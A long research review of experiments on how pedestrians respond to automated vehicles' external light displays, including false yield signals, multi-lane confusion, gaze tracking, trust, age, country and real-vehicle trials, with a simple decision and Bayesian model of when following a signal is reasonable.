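Wilbrink and Oehl, of the German Aerospace Center, tested such a band with two automated vehicles approaching from opposite sides of a virtual shared space. Either both vehicles yielded, only one did, or neither did. A yielding vehicle slowed gently from 20 km/h over about 5.5 seconds. The 40 participants, aged 20 to 43, had seen demonstrations of the displays. A sign showed that their train would leave in two minutes.

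When both vehicles yielded, participants started to cross 12.7 seconds into the trial with the light band, compared with 13.9 seconds without a display. The band also reduced mental workload in these trials. With simulated augmented-reality glasses, which drew the vehicle's path and stopping line on the road, participants started to cross at 11.5 seconds. The glasses may have saved more time because a light band doesn't show the path or stopping line.

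When only one vehicle or neither yielded, the band no longer reduced workload, but the glasses still did. Participants still found the vehicles easier to understand with the band than without it, and they also felt safer. The increase in their safety ratings did not depend significantly on how many vehicles yielded, which makes the feeling of safety a poor guide to the actual danger. When neither vehicle yielded, the average rating was 4.80 out of 7 with the band and 4.45 without a display.

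A person could follow one vehicle's signal into the path of the other only in the trials where one vehicle yielded and the other did not. Wilbrink and Oehl did not analyse crossing times in these trials, because participants had to wait for the non-yielding vehicle to pass. The experiment shows that a light band becomes less helpful when vehicles behave differently from each other, but it does not show whether the band leads anyone to step out at the wrong moment.

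### Different signals in different lanes

Ye and colleagues looked for that mistake in their 2026 eye-tracking study. Two streams of automated vehicles passed in adjacent lanes at 14.4 km/h, four seconds apart. The vehicles in each lane had either no display, a state message such as "Braking", or an instruction such as "Walk". In some trials, one lane yielded and the other did not. Each participant completed 18 trials. The table shows their average wait before crossing, in seconds.

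| Near lane | No display in far lane | State message in far lane | Instruction in far lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No display** | 11.7 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| **State message** | 8.9 | 15.0 | 14.2 |
| **Instruction** | 7.6 | 13.4 | 13.6 |

A display in one lane shortened the wait, but displays in both lanes made it longer than with no display. Participants also reported more mental effort when both lanes had displays. They apparently needed time to work out how the two messages fitted together.

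A display in the far lane shortened the wait even when the near lane had none. That display gave no direct information about the near vehicle, whose path participants would cross first. Some participants may have applied the signal to the wrong lane, but others may just have planned the second half of their crossing sooner.

Ye and colleagues identified misled participants by comparing each crossing with trials in which the other lane had no display. They counted a person as misled if the person spent less than a minimum time, derived from those trials, both looking at the non-yielding vehicles and waiting for them. By this definition, the near lane's signal misled people about the far lane in about 22.5% of cases. The researchers concluded that people were misled mainly by a signal from a yielding vehicle in the lane they were not dealing with at that moment.

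This definition measures attention and haste, not whether someone steps in front of a vehicle. It would count a person as misled even if they glanced briefly at a car, judged it correctly and crossed safely. It does capture how a truthful signal from one car leads a person to stop checking another, which single-car experiments cannot do.

Instructions misled people more often than state messages when the signals in the two lanes differed. This doesn't contradict Eisele and colleagues' finding that the state message was more misleading than the intent message, because the experiments involved different errors and an instruction is not the same as a statement of intent. "Braking" plainly describes one car but leaves it unclear whom the car is braking for. With "Walk", it is clear that a pedestrian is being addressed, but not how much of the street the instruction covers.

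### Linked displays

One proposed solution is to connect the vehicles so that a display reports on the whole crossing. Tran, Parker and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested this in virtual reality with 32 people on a road with one lane in each direction. An automated car in the near lane always yielded. In the far lane, an automated car yielded, a human-driven car yielded, or no vehicle yielded.

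With unlinked displays, each automated car projected a green zebra crossing onto the road when it stopped, regardless of the other lane. With linked displays, the near car projected a red crossing while the far lane was unsafe and changed it to green once both lanes were safe. Red was supposed to mean that people could proceed, but with more care. Each participant crossed three times with each kind of display and three times without any, for 288 trials in total.

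In all 29 collisions, the participant safely crossed in front of the car that had stopped for them and was then hit by a car in the far lane.

| | No display | Unlinked displays | Linked displays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions in 96 trials | 7 | 10 | 12 |
| Average time from the near car's braking to the first step (s) | 12.8 | 10.5 | 12.2 |

The differences in collisions were not statistically significant, and the researchers' model was a weak test because collisions were rare. The results do not establish that the displays caused any harm, but they also do not suggest that linking them prevented any. Participants still felt safer with either kind of display than with none, but only the unlinked displays led them to start crossing significantly earlier.

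In interviews afterward, participants attributed 13 collisions to misjudging the distance or the time they needed, partly because of the limits of virtual reality. They attributed another 10 to assuming that the vehicles, especially automated ones, would stop or slow down. People can misplace their trust in a car this way even when it has no display. Participants blamed only 3 collisions on misreading a display, which was unlinked in each case. They had thought the green crossing covered the whole street when it applied to only one lane.

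One of the three had received a correct explanation of linked displays before the experiment and believed that the unlinked ones worked the same way. The same confusion could arise on the street if some manufacturers link their displays and others don't. Five other participants understood the unlinked signal because they noticed that the projection covered only half the road.

Participants also interpreted the red crossing differently. Some would not step out, some became more watchful, and seven of the 16 people without a prior explanation crossed as usual because they saw a zebra crossing and a stationary car. Six of the 12 collisions with linked displays happened when no vehicle in the far lane yielded, although the crossing stayed red throughout.

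Even when the cars had no display, 11 participants wondered whether a stationary car was waiting for them or had stopped for some other reason, such as a technical fault. Twelve said they waited a little longer to make sure it stayed where it was.

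## Is it reasonable to follow the display, and can gaze show who checks?

Calling a pedestrian's decision to step out on a false light "misuse" implies that it was a mistake. Whether it was depends on how reliable the light has been, how much time following it saves and how bad a collision would be.

### A simple decision model

The following model is an illustration, not a description of how people think. A pedestrian can step out now or wait until the car's motion is clear. Let p be the probability that the car will yield, B the benefit of crossing at once instead of waiting, and C the cost of being hit. Waiting counts as zero. If every car that fails to yield hits the pedestrian, the expected value of stepping out is:

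pB − (1 − p)C

Stepping out at once therefore pays only if:

p > C ÷ (B + C)

If a collision is as bad as crossing at once is good, the threshold is 50%. If it is 19 times as bad, the threshold is 95%. On a real road the ratio is much higher, because a truthful display typically saves only a second or so. If someone saves one second by crossing at once and would give up at most an hour to avoid being hit, the ratio is 3,600 and the threshold is 99.97%. Most people would give up far more than an hour, which makes the threshold even higher.

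The model overstates the risk of stepping out, because some people who step out in front of a non-yielding car notice in time and step back. If only one such step in ten ended in a collision, the threshold in the one-hour example would fall to 99.7%. Continuing to watch the car after stepping out reduces the risk, but p still has to be very high.

### What the light and the braking each add

Bayes' rule describes how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. It is simplest with odds:

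odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the evidence is when the car is yielding than when it is not.

The 2020 Leeds experiment provides numbers for the light. In the 36 main trials before the first failure, 24 cars yielded, so the odds were 2 to 1 before a participant knew whether the light would come on. All 18 cars with the light on yielded. Taken literally, this record would make yielding certain, which is too strong a conclusion from 18 cases. A standard correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

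(18 + 1) ÷ (18 + 2) = 95%

That gives odds of 19 to 1, so the light multiplied the original odds by 9.5. Of the 18 cars that stayed dark, 6 yielded, so their odds were 1 to 2.

The experiment provides no such ratio for braking, so the next table uses invented ones. In the table, apparent braking is 10 times as common in yielding cars as in non-yielding ones, and two seconds without visible braking is 20 times as common in non-yielding cars as in yielding ones.

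| What the pedestrian has seen | Odds that the car will yield | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A car approaching | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| The light stays dark | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| The light stays dark, but the car seems to brake | 5 to 1 | 83% |
| The light comes on | 19 to 1 | 95% |
| The light comes on and the car seems to brake | 190 to 1 | 99.5% |
| The light comes on, but the car doesn't brake for two seconds | About 1 to 1 | 49% |

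Checking is valuable because the chance that the car will yield differs so much between the last two rows. The light looks the same in both, but by waiting briefly a pedestrian can tell a car that will almost certainly yield from one that is as likely as not to drive on. Even with both the light and early braking, the chance of yielding is below the 99.97% in the one-hour example, so a cautious person would wait for more braking.

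Multiplying the two ratios is correct only if misleading braking is no more common in cars with a false light than in other non-yielding cars. This assumption fails if the same decision turns on the light and applies the brakes, for example because the software misjudges where a pedestrian is standing or the car is yielding to someone further along the road. Every non-yielding car with its light on would then brake too, so braking would not distinguish these cars from the ones that stop. Its likelihood ratio would be 1, and the odds would stay at 19 to 1 instead of rising to 190 to 1.

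In the Leeds failure trials, only the light was wrong, and pedestrians can catch that kind of fault by checking the car's motion. In the 2024 queueing experiment, the signal and the braking had the same cause, so seeing the car slow gave pedestrians little information beyond the signal.

### Was it a mistake to follow the light?

There is a good case that following the display was reasonable for the participants at Leeds. A collision in the simulator could not injure them, so their threshold was probably well below 95%. The 95% estimate of p may also be too low. Kaleefathullah and colleagues had told participants what the light meant, and the one practice car with its light on had yielded. Participants who believed what they were told had good reason to put p close to 100%.

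Participants waited when the car's light was off, although 33% of those cars yielded, and crossed when it was on, when 95% yielded. They behaved as if a simulated collision was between half and 19 times as bad as crossing at once was good. That range is plausible for an experiment in which the worst outcome was a fright. The failure trials did frighten participants, whose average ratings of risk in those trials were between 7.8 and 8.9 out of 10.

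The second failure trial is harder to explain by counting. By then the light had been right in 24 of 25 trials, and the same correction gives 25 ÷ 27, or 93%. The estimate had hardly changed, but the number of people on the road when the car passed fell from 19 to 5. If each person had kept the same threshold and only updated the count, 14 people would have needed thresholds between 93% and 95%. They more likely gave the failure extra weight, found the collision worse than expected, or started to check.

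The same behaviour is much harder to defend on a road. Under the rule of succession, reaching the 99.97% threshold would take about 3,600 correct signals in a row, or about a year for a pedestrian who met ten signalling cars a day. If being hit meant losing a year of life instead of an hour, the pedestrian would need more than 31 million correct signals. Nobody can learn from their own crossings that a display is reliable enough to follow without checking. They would have to rely on test results or a whole fleet's record, which this calculation leaves out.

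So the 36% at Leeds shows that people stop waiting for confirmation when a signal has always been right and a mistake has little consequence. It is not evidence that a third of people are irrational, and it does not predict how many would follow a false light in traffic.

### Would people check more on a real road?

If checking depends on how harmful a mistake would be, real danger should encourage it. *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints* (2025) illustrates this with simulated pedestrians that learned by trial and error and were penalized for collisions. When they were also penalized for crossing fast, they learned to look towards the oncoming car. Without that penalty, they could cross quickly, the car rarely affected them, and their gaze stayed closer to the centre. The model shows when watching a car is worthwhile,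 but real people may not watch even then.

Pedestrians may check a vehicle's motion less in traffic than in an experiment, where crossing is their only task. In traffic they may also be talking, hurrying or reading a message. *Interaction Effects of Pedestrian Behavior, Smartphone Distraction and External Communication* (Lanzer, Koniakowsky and colleagues, 2023) cites observational studies from several countries in which 20% to 30% of pedestrians used a phone while crossing.

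The researchers tested this distraction in virtual reality with 115 people. In half of the trials, participants held a virtual phone and had to say whether each new letter matched the previous one. Traffic was dense for the first 28 seconds, and then an automated car stopped for them. While waiting on the pavement, the 59 participants with usable gaze data looked at the traffic about 10 times on average when they had the phone and no display, compared with 19 times when they had the display and no phone.

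However, the phone did not make people rash. They started to cross later when using it, and all the crossings in the analysis began after the car had stopped. With the display, people started less than a tenth of a second earlier on average. The display also made them feel safer and reduced their effort, but only when they weren't using the phone. The experiment had no false signals, so it can't show whether a distracted person would follow one.

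Mental effort without a phone had the opposite effect on timing. Eisma, Reiff and colleagues (2021), in *External human-machine interfaces*, showed 103 students photographs of a car with a message such as "WALK" or "BRAKING" and asked whether they could cross. The students answered faster in the two-thirds of trials where they also had to remember two or five digits, possibly because they hurried so as not to forget them. Because a photograph contains no motion to check, the result shows that a busy person may spend less time on a display's message, but not whether they would ignore a car that keeps its speed.

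Distraction could also protect people from a false light, because they might not notice it. Kaleefathullah and colleagues warn that untrained pedestrians in real traffic might overlook the light strips. The greatest danger would come from a signal bright enough to catch a distracted pedestrian's attention, if that person then looked back at their phone instead of at the car. None of these experiments tested that situation.

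### Where people look as a vehicle approaches

Eye tracking seems to offer a more direct way to find out who checks. In *Gaze patterns in pedestrian interaction with vehicles* (2019), Dey and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 26 people as a real car with a human driver slowed for them. People looked at their surroundings or the road ahead of the car when it was far away, and their gaze gradually moved to the windscreen as it came closer. *Analytical Study on the Exposedness of Potential Positions for External Human-Machine Interfaces* (2025) describes the same general shift, from the bumper at a distance to the windscreen close up.

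People may look at the windscreen late because they judge the car's motion from a distance and then seek confirmation from the driver. If so, the late look is a way of checking the motion against the driver, not against a display.

*Not all explicit cues help communicate*, a 2024 study of vehicle appearance, compared cars with and without a driver. Participants watched videos on a screen with an eye tracker, and 55 of the 61 recruited provided usable gaze data. The car drove at 50 km/h for three seconds and then either braked or kept its speed. When it braked, people looked more often at the grille and bonnet than at the windscreen. Individual looks at the windscreen lasted longest when there was a driver behind it. People looked at the roof in only about 8% of trials, although some cars had a sensor there.

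### Does a display hold people's attention?

In the same study, some braking cars showed a pulsing pedestrian symbol on the grille. With this display, people looked more at the grille and less at the windscreen. They also looked less at the bonnet than they did with cars that had only a text label or a roof sensor. They decided to cross after 7.5 seconds on average with the display and about 8.6 seconds with the other cars.

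The researchers think the symbol gave people enough evidence to cross, so they needed to look at less of the car. That would be concerning if they had stopped watching its motion, but looking at less of the car doesn't show this, because a person can see it slowing by looking at the grille just as well as the bonnet. People who decided a second earlier may also have had less time to look around. The symbol always matched what the car did, so anyone who checked would have found nothing wrong.

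In *Should an external human-machine interface flash or just show text?*, Eisma, van Gent and de Winter (2023) showed animated traffic scenes to 23 people, who pressed a key when they felt it was safe to cross. A flashing light caught their attention briefly, and text held it longer. They looked at the approaching car longest when it had no display. Both displays led to faster responses, with no significant difference between them.

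A student thesis from Delft, *The effect of cognitive load on the effectiveness of external Human-Machine Interfaces*, likewise found that people's focus on the stopping car dispersed soonest after a light signal. A short look at a light could mean that people understood it quickly and had time to watch the car, or that they trusted it and looked away. The thesis participants seem to have turned their attention elsewhere, which is closer to what people who don't check would do. They may also have been looking for other traffic, which is sensible.

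In virtual reality, displays have sometimes made little difference to gaze. Colley and colleagues found that participants playing pedestrians divided their looks between automated cars, other cars and people in about the same proportions with and without a light band. The researchers estimated from a statistical model that when other pedestrians were crossing nearby, participants first looked at the automated car after about 0.8 seconds without the band and 0.9 seconds with it. But Ye and colleagues found that displays can change how people divide their attention between vehicles on a street with several lanes.

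### Looking for other traffic

A person can check a display against the car's motion and still forget to check the other lane. *Impact of External Human–Machine Interface Communication Strategies of Automated Vehicles* (2021) examined whether people check the other lane, using 62 participants in virtual reality. A car approached from the left, and the researchers recorded whether participants turned their heads to the right, where other traffic could appear. These "gaze checks" therefore do not measure whether people compared the light with the braking.

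Participants turned to the right in about 28% to 30% of trials while standing at the kerb and in 2% to 5% while crossing. Neither rate differed significantly between cars with no display, cars with a steady light and cars with a light that signalled what the car had seen or was about to do. But participants decided to cross about 0.6 seconds earlier with the signalling light.

In the last trial, pressing the button to cross made another car turn into the street from the right. Only two participants looked that way while crossing, and the rest (96.8%) had a near miss. This doesn't establish that they blindly trusted the display, because the last trial always included a signalling car, so there was no comparison without one, and hardly anyone had looked right while crossing in front of the other cars either. The researchers had also told participants that a car would definitely stop once it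 began to brake or signal, and the street was quiet.

In an earlier experiment cited by the 2021 study, Kitazaki and Daimon did find fewer checks of oncoming traffic with a signalling display than with a steady one. The evidence on whether displays make people neglect other lanes is therefore mixed.

### Why a look at the vehicle does not prove checking

At 39 metres, where the car in the 2024 study began to brake, an eye tracker can't show whether a person is reading the light or judging the braking. A car 1.8 metres wide spans about 2.6 degrees at that distance, and a person's sharpest vision covers roughly two degrees. Someone who looks at the light therefore also sees most of the front of the car and how fast it appears to grow.

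People also take in information from places they are not looking at. In half of their comparison, Eisma and colleagues (2023) blurred everything outside a circle around the point where a participant was looking. Participants then moved their eyes less and responded more slowly, so they had probably been using their peripheral vision when nothing was blurred. A pedestrian looking at a phone or the far kerb might still notice that a car has slowed.

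A long look doesn't prove that a pedestrian is checking the vehicle's motion either. In an experiment with a self-driving robotic wheelchair, *What Is the Gaze Behavior of Pedestrians* (2020) found that people tended to look at the vehicle for longer when they did not understand what it was going to do, so a long look may show confusion instead of careful checking. However, Colley and colleagues found that across pedestrians, cyclists and drivers, the time spent looking at the automated vehicle was unrelated to how well people said they understood it.

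The order in which people look at parts of the car could be more informative, but the 2024 study reported how often and how long they looked at each part, not the order. Colley and colleagues came closer by measuring how soon people first looked at the automated vehicle, but this did not predict how safe they felt. They did not test whether it predicted when people crossed, and all their vehicles yielded. There is no good evidence yet that the order of looks predicts crossing.

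Gaze is more useful for ruling out checking than for confirming it. If a light comes on before the car brakes, and a pedestrian looks away at once and steps out without looking back, they had little chance to check the signal against the car's motion. To show that someone used the braking, researchers would have to control what the person can see of it. Kaleefathullah and colleagues recommended experiments in which the scene responds to where a person is looking, which could hide the car's motion at chosen moments. Such methods can change the behaviour they are meant to measure, as the slower responses in the blurring experiment suggest.

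## Do experience, instruction, age and country change how much people check?

Most participants in the experiments so far were adults who saw an unfamiliar display in a single session. On public roads, some pedestrians would see the same signal every day for years, some would never learn what it means, and some would be children. Researchers have studied these differences mainly through ratings, which can show whether one group trusts a display more than another. Only the way people cross can show whether one group checks less.

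### Three days with a display

Colley, Kornmüller and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Effects of External Communication of Automated Vehicles in the USA*, invited 24 people aged 20 to 35 to a virtual reality laboratory in Ulm on three days within a week. Each day, participants crossed a two-lane road four times. They encountered automated cars with or without a slow pulsing light band, in traffic that was either fully automated or mixed with ordinary cars. The cars drove at 50 km/h and braked for anyone who stood at the kerb, stepped into the road or had waited for 20 seconds.

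The table shows averages for the first and last days, combining trials with and without the display. All four changes were statistically significant.

| | Day 1 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the vehicles (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 4.11 |
| Feeling of safety (−3 to +3) | 1.77 | 2.38 |
| Mental workload (1 to 20) | 6.17 | 4.54 |
| Total crossing time (s) | 20.2 | 18.7 |

With practice, participants found the task easier and finished it faster. These gains did not depend reliably on the display, so participants may just have got used to the virtual street.

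According to the abstract, repeated encounters also increased trust, but the results section does not report any change in trust from day to day. Trust averaged 4.27 out of 5 with the display and 3.98 without it.

Crossings took 20.3 seconds on average with the display and 18.5 without it, although the paper's discussion lists shorter crossing times among the display's benefits. Crossings took longest in mixed traffic with the display, where Colley and colleagues think participants were waiting for the automated car's signal. Time spent on the pavement seems to have risen over the three days with the display and fallen without it.

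People did not set off sooner with the display, which they should have done if experience had taught them to rely on the light instead of watching the car slow. But a longer wait does not show that they checked the car's motion, since a person may wait for the light and then step out without looking at how the car is moving. The display was always truthful, so the experiment could not distinguish waiting for the light from waiting to see the car slow.

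Participants rated the lights as having more influence on their decisions over the three days, yet some commented that they had stopped paying attention to the lights. Even when the cars had no yield signal, participants rated this influence at 3.74 out of 7. They may have been thinking of a small cyan marker that identified the automated cars in every trial.

The collision results are inconclusive. The averages correspond to about 14 collisions in 144 crossings with the display and 19 in 144 without it. Colley and colleagues report this difference as highly significant, but they used a rank-based test, which can be unreliable when nearly all the values are zero.

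They then ran a similar three-day experiment online, in which 13 Germans and 15 Americans crossed a virtual road with a keyboard and mouse. These participants waited 6.0 seconds on the pavement with the display and 9.1 seconds without it, and they had more collisions when there was a display. Both results are the opposite of those in the headset experiment.

The method also affected the ratings. The German participants' trust averaged 4.16 in the headset and 3.53 online. This gap is about twice the difference the display made in either experiment. The headset and online groups were different people, but the gap is still a reason not to read much into small differences between studies that used different equipment.

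### Trust over weeks and after a malfunction

Trust may take longer than a few days to grow. Hensch and colleagues describe a 2020 video study by Faas, Kao and Baumann in which trust in a display rose steadily across three sessions over three weeks. If a display has been right every time, people should trust it more, but this becomes dangerous if they also stop checking the vehicle's motion. Researchers could test whether they do by adding a false signal after the last session.

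*Calibrating Pedestrians' Trust in Automated Vehicles* (Faas, Kraus and colleagues, 2021) examines whether an intent display helps pedestrians calibrate their trust and cross safely. According to Hensch and colleagues, participants' trust fell only temporarily after a single malfunction. Faas and colleagues concluded that people continually adjust their trust in a display based on their experience with it.

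A temporary fall in trust could be a sign of good calibration, since one error barely changes a long record of correct signals. But trust would also recover if people had forgotten the error or decided it didn't matter. A stronger test would be to show groups displays with different error rates and see whether their trust differed accordingly.

Even if people's trust were well calibrated, we could not infer from it whether they check the signal against the car's motion. In the 2020 Leeds experiment, trust recovered in both groups after the false signals, but only one group stopped stepping out in front of the car.

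### Explaining what a signal means

A pedestrian who doesn't know what a light means has little reason to follow it. In *Importance of Instruction for Pedestrian–Automated Driving Vehicle Interaction*, Liu, Hirayama and Watanabe (2021) tested the effect of an explanation with a real car in an underground car park at Toyota Stadium in Japan. The 32 participants, aged 23 to 68, crossed in front of a left-hand-drive Prius that averaged about 4 km/h. To make the car look driverless, the researchers hid the driver behind mirror film and left the right-hand seat, where Japanese drivers normally sit, empty.

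Once the car had stopped, its display showed the Japanese for "does not move". After the participant had crossed, the message blinked twice, then the car drove off. The researchers chose the wording partly because it is ambiguous. A pedestrian could think the car had broken down and needed help, and couldn't tell from the message how long it would wait.

Each participant met the car five times in each of four situations, always in the same order. First, a dummy driver waved them across. The car then appeared without a driver or a display, then with the display, and finally with the display after the researchers had explained when the message appears and what the blinking means. The table shows the share of trials in which participants strongly agreed with each statement.

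| | Driver who waves | No driver, no display | Display | Display after explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car's intention was easy to understand | 59% | 23% | 54% | 66% |
| The car's behaviour was easy to predict | 56% | 18% | 43% | 61% |

The improvements after the explanation were significant, and participants also felt more relieved when they crossed. Before the explanation, they trusted the car with the display less than the one with a driver, but afterwards there was no significant difference in trust.

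Hesitation changed much less. Participants denied hesitating in 65% of trials before the explanation and 68% after. They may have hesitated little because Liu and colleagues had told them at the start that the car would stop at a line marked by two pylons.

Because the order was fixed, practice could account for part of the improvement. Before hearing the explanation, participants had already met the car 15 times, five of them with the display. The message also came on only after the car had stopped, so participants had no braking to compare it with. They could still have checked whether the car stayed stopped, but Liu and colleagues left the analysis of participants' walking for later work.

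### How an explanation can also mislead

Explaining a signal helps people use it when it is correct, but also gives them a reason to act on it when it is false. In the 2020 Leeds experiment, participants had read what the light meant, and more than a third were on the road when the car first failed to yield. Familiarity can have a similar effect. In the queueing experiment by Lee and colleagues, familiar flashing headlights increased risky crossings, while an unfamiliar light band had no detectable effect.

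An explanation does not always have this result. Participants in the 2026 Leeds experiment also knew what the light meant, but the false signal had no significant effect on their crossings. None of these experiments tested the same false signal on people with and without an explanation, so they can't establish how much the explanation contributed.

Kaleefathullah and colleagues concluded that people need education about what displays can do. This education would have to cover a display's limits as well as its meaning. Liu and colleagues wrote that pedestrians should learn about these limits, but they told their participants only what the display does when it works.

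Telling pedestrians the failure rate might not be enough. If a display were wrong once in 1,000 signals, a pedestrian could be 99.9% confident in it. That is below the 99.97% threshold in the example where a collision loses the pedestrian only an hour, even though it sounds very safe. Waiting until the car visibly slows would probably be an easier rule to remember, but teaching it would reduce the time the display saves.

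### Older adults

Hensch and colleagues compared 19 people aged 23 to 38 with 17 aged 65 to 77. Participants watched videos of a car approaching at 15 km/h and imagined walking across an empty parking space. A steady light in the windscreen meant only that the car was driving itself, and a sweeping light meant it would yield. The car either drove straight past the space or began to turn into it.

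In all 18 trials of the first block, the light matched the car's movement. In the second block, it was wrong in 6 of 18 trials. Nobody had warned participants about malfunctions, although they could reread the explanation of the lights at any time.

| Rating | At the start | After 18 correct signals | After the block with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 7) | 4.75 | 5.32 | 4.04 |
| Usefulness (−2 to +2) | 1.16 | 1.38 | 0.81 |
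| Feeling of safety (1 to 7) | – | 5.69 | 4.22 |

The older group trusted the display more overall, with an average of 5.17 compared with 4.29 for the younger group. After the errors, ratings of the display's usefulness and satisfaction with it fell significantly less in the older group than in the younger group, but the drop in trust was not significantly smaller.

Hensch and colleagues interpret this as a tendency towards over-reliance in older people, but the ratings are weak evidence for that. Older participants may like such displays more, and a display that was right in 12 of the last 18 trials could still seem useful. The researchers also suggest that some older participants had trouble remembering how often the display had failed, because they rated it only at the end of each block, but the study did not test memory.

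The malfunctions also differed from those in the Leeds failure trials. When the light falsely signalled yielding, the car drove straight past the parking space, so it never crossed the participant's path. The dangerous error was a steady light on a car that turned into the space. A participant misled by it would have taken the lack of a yield signal to mean that the car was going straight on.

Participants pressed a key when they would no longer cross, mainly to keep them from tiring of watching, but the analysis covers only their ratings. The rating closest to a measure of checking was how vigilant they said they were towards the display. It rose from 88 to 91 out of 100 after the errors, with no significant difference between the age groups. However, people can watch a display closely without comparing it with the car's motion, and a score that starts at 88 has little room to rise.

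The 2026 Leeds experiment measured actual steps, and older participants waited longer than younger ones before late crossings. The false light had no significant effect on either group. The evidence that older people over-rely on displays therefore comes from ratings, and the available evidence on their behaviour doesn't support that claim. A mistake could still be more dangerous for older people, because they generally take longer to react and cross.

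### Children

In *Deciding when to cross in front of an autonomous vehicle*, Subramanian, O'Neal and colleagues (2024) compared adults with children aged 8 to 12. They varied how the vehicle braked and when its display came on, and measured behaviour by recording when participants entered the road.

Both children and adults waited longer when the vehicle braked abruptly than when it braked gradually. When it braked gradually and the display came on early, both groups entered the road well before the vehicle stopped.

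They had not necessarily ignored the vehicle's motion, because it may already have been visibly slowing. This resembles the 2020 Leeds experiment, where people responded to a reliable early light by starting to cross while the car was still moving. A person with this habit has less time to notice if the car stops slowing.

Jodie Plumert, one of the researchers, warned manufacturers against turning the signal on early. "People hate to wait," she said in the University of Iowa's *Iowa researchers say clear, well-timed signals on cars provide safest outcomes*. According to the university, the children understood the green and red lights naturally, so the risk did not come from misunderstanding the signal.

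Subramanian and colleagues found that children relied too much on gradual braking as a sign of yielding when the vehicle had no display. Checking a vehicle's motion gives a child little protection from a false signal if the child misreads that motion. In the queueing experiment with adults, the car that did not yield was the one that braked more gently. A child who thought gentle braking meant the car would stop could step out in front of such a car, with or without a display.

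### Germany and the United States

Colley and colleagues ran one of the few experiments, conducted online, that compared how people in different countries crossed. The Americans collided with cars more often than the Germans, and their collisions increased over the three days. Trust did not differ significantly between the two groups, so comparing trust ratings alone would have missed the difference in collisions.

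Colley and colleagues think the Americans had more collisions because they stepped out earlier, while the Germans waited longer for the car to stop or signal. The Americans may have checked less, or they may have been more willing to take risks in a game-like task where a collision does no harm. With 15 people in one group and 13 in the other, a few reckless players could also have had a large effect.

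Pedestrians in different countries take different risks even when cars have no displays. Colley and colleagues cite observations at traffic lights in which French pedestrians took more risks than Japanese ones. A study comparing how people in different countries respond to a false yield signal therefore needs to measure, as a baseline, how often pedestrians in each country step out in front of a car that has no signal and does not yield.

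A message can also increase trust without increasing compliance. In an online video study by Lanzer and colleagues, summarised by Colley and colleagues, polite messages from an automated delivery vehicle increased trust and acceptance among both German and Chinese participants, but increased compliance only among the Chinese participants.

### Five countries online

The broadest comparison of false signals comes from the German Aerospace Center. In work presented in 2026, Oehl and colleagues repeated online experiments from Germany, Japan and Singapore with Dutch and British participants. The vehicles either yielded or did not, and they showed no light, a steady light or a light signalling that they would yield. Participants rated how willing they were to cross, how safe they felt, and how trustworthy and supportive they found the display.

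People in all five countries were more willing to cross when the vehicle showed the yield signal than when it showed a steady light or no light. How much they over-relied on a signal that contradicted the vehicle's motion differed only slightly between countries.

The similarity between countries makes it unlikely that the earlier German result was peculiar to German participants. It does not make the result more likely to hold at a real kerb, because online questions could lead people in every country to give the light too much weight. All five countries are wealthy and have comparatively safe roads, so the findings may not apply in places where drivers yield less reliably.

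### What turn indicators can add

Turn indicators are a much older signal of a vehicle's intention, and drivers sometimes forget to switch them on or off. Where this happens often, other road users have good reason to give more weight to a vehicle's speed and position. If people carry this habit over to new displays, pedestrians in those places might check the display against the vehicle's motion more from the start.

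Sheppard, Lee and colleagues (2023) compared British and Malaysian drivers in *Cross-cultural effects on drivers’ use of explicit and implicit communicative cues*. Participants watched clips of cars and motorcycles approaching a junction and judged whether each vehicle would turn. The clips ended just before any turn began, and the researchers varied whether the indicator was valid. A clip with an invalid indicator is much like a failure trial, because participants who rely on the indicator will answer wrongly, while those who read the vehicle's motion can still be right. If Malaysian drivers have learned to doubt indicators, an invalid one should mislead them less than it misleads British drivers.

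An earlier experiment, *The effect of motion and signalling on drivers' ability to predict intentions* (Lee and Sheppard, 2016), isolated the effect of motion more directly. It used moving clips of approaching vehicles and still images of each clip's final frame, with valid or invalid signals. A still image shows the vehicle's position and indicator but not its change in speed, so any advantage of the moving clip must come from motion.

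These are drivers' judgements about whether a vehicle will turn, and a wrong answer had no consequences. They can show how people in two countries weigh a signal against motion, but not whether a pedestrian in either country would wait for a car to slow. A University of Leeds project is using driving simulators and observations on real roads to compare road users in Britain and Malaysia, which have very different accident and death rates. Its researchers say it is not yet known whether findings from one setting apply in the other.

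## Do the laboratory results hold for real vehicles?

Trials with real vehicles confirm that a truthful display can make people cross sooner, although less consistently than in simulators. The real-vehicle trials provide much less evidence about false signals.

### A pulsing light on a real van

In *From Visions to Reality* (2024), Lau, Nguyen and colleagues had 43 people cross a 5.2-metre road on a closed test track in Braunschweig. A Mercedes van approached at 30 km/h with its driver hidden behind blacked-out windows, and the researchers told participants that the van drove itself.

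The van either braked early, from 27.5 metres away, or late and harder, from 20 metres. In both cases it stopped 7.5 metres short of the participant's path. A cyan strip below the windscreen was off, steadily lit to show that the van was driving itself, or pulsing to signal that it was yielding. The pulsing always began at 27.5 metres, so when the van braked late, the signal came on about 0.9 seconds before the van began to slow. For that moment the participant faced the same situation as in a failure trial, although the van then did yield.

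On average, participants stepped out 1.52 seconds after braking began when the van showed the pulsing light, 2.50 seconds after with no light, and 2.66 seconds after with the steady light. Their measured reaction times were shorter for late braking than for early braking, but timing started 0.9 seconds later for late braking. The next table, calculated from the published averages and braking rates, uses the same starting point for both to show when people stepped out and what the van was doing at that moment.

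| Braking and light | First step after van passes 27.5 m (s) | Van's speed at first step (km/h) | Van's distance at first step (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, no light | 3.1 | 11 | 10 |
| Late, no light | 2.8 | 11 | 9 |
| Early, pulsing light | 2.0 | 18 | 14 |
| Late, pulsing light | 2.0 | 19 | 13 |

Without a light, people set off when the van had slowed to about 11 km/h, whichever way it braked, as we would expect if they were waiting until they could tell from its motion that it was yielding. With the pulsing light, they set off at 18 or 19 km/h, when the van had lost more than a third of its speed. The average participant may therefore still have needed some braking to confirm the signal, but less than without the light.

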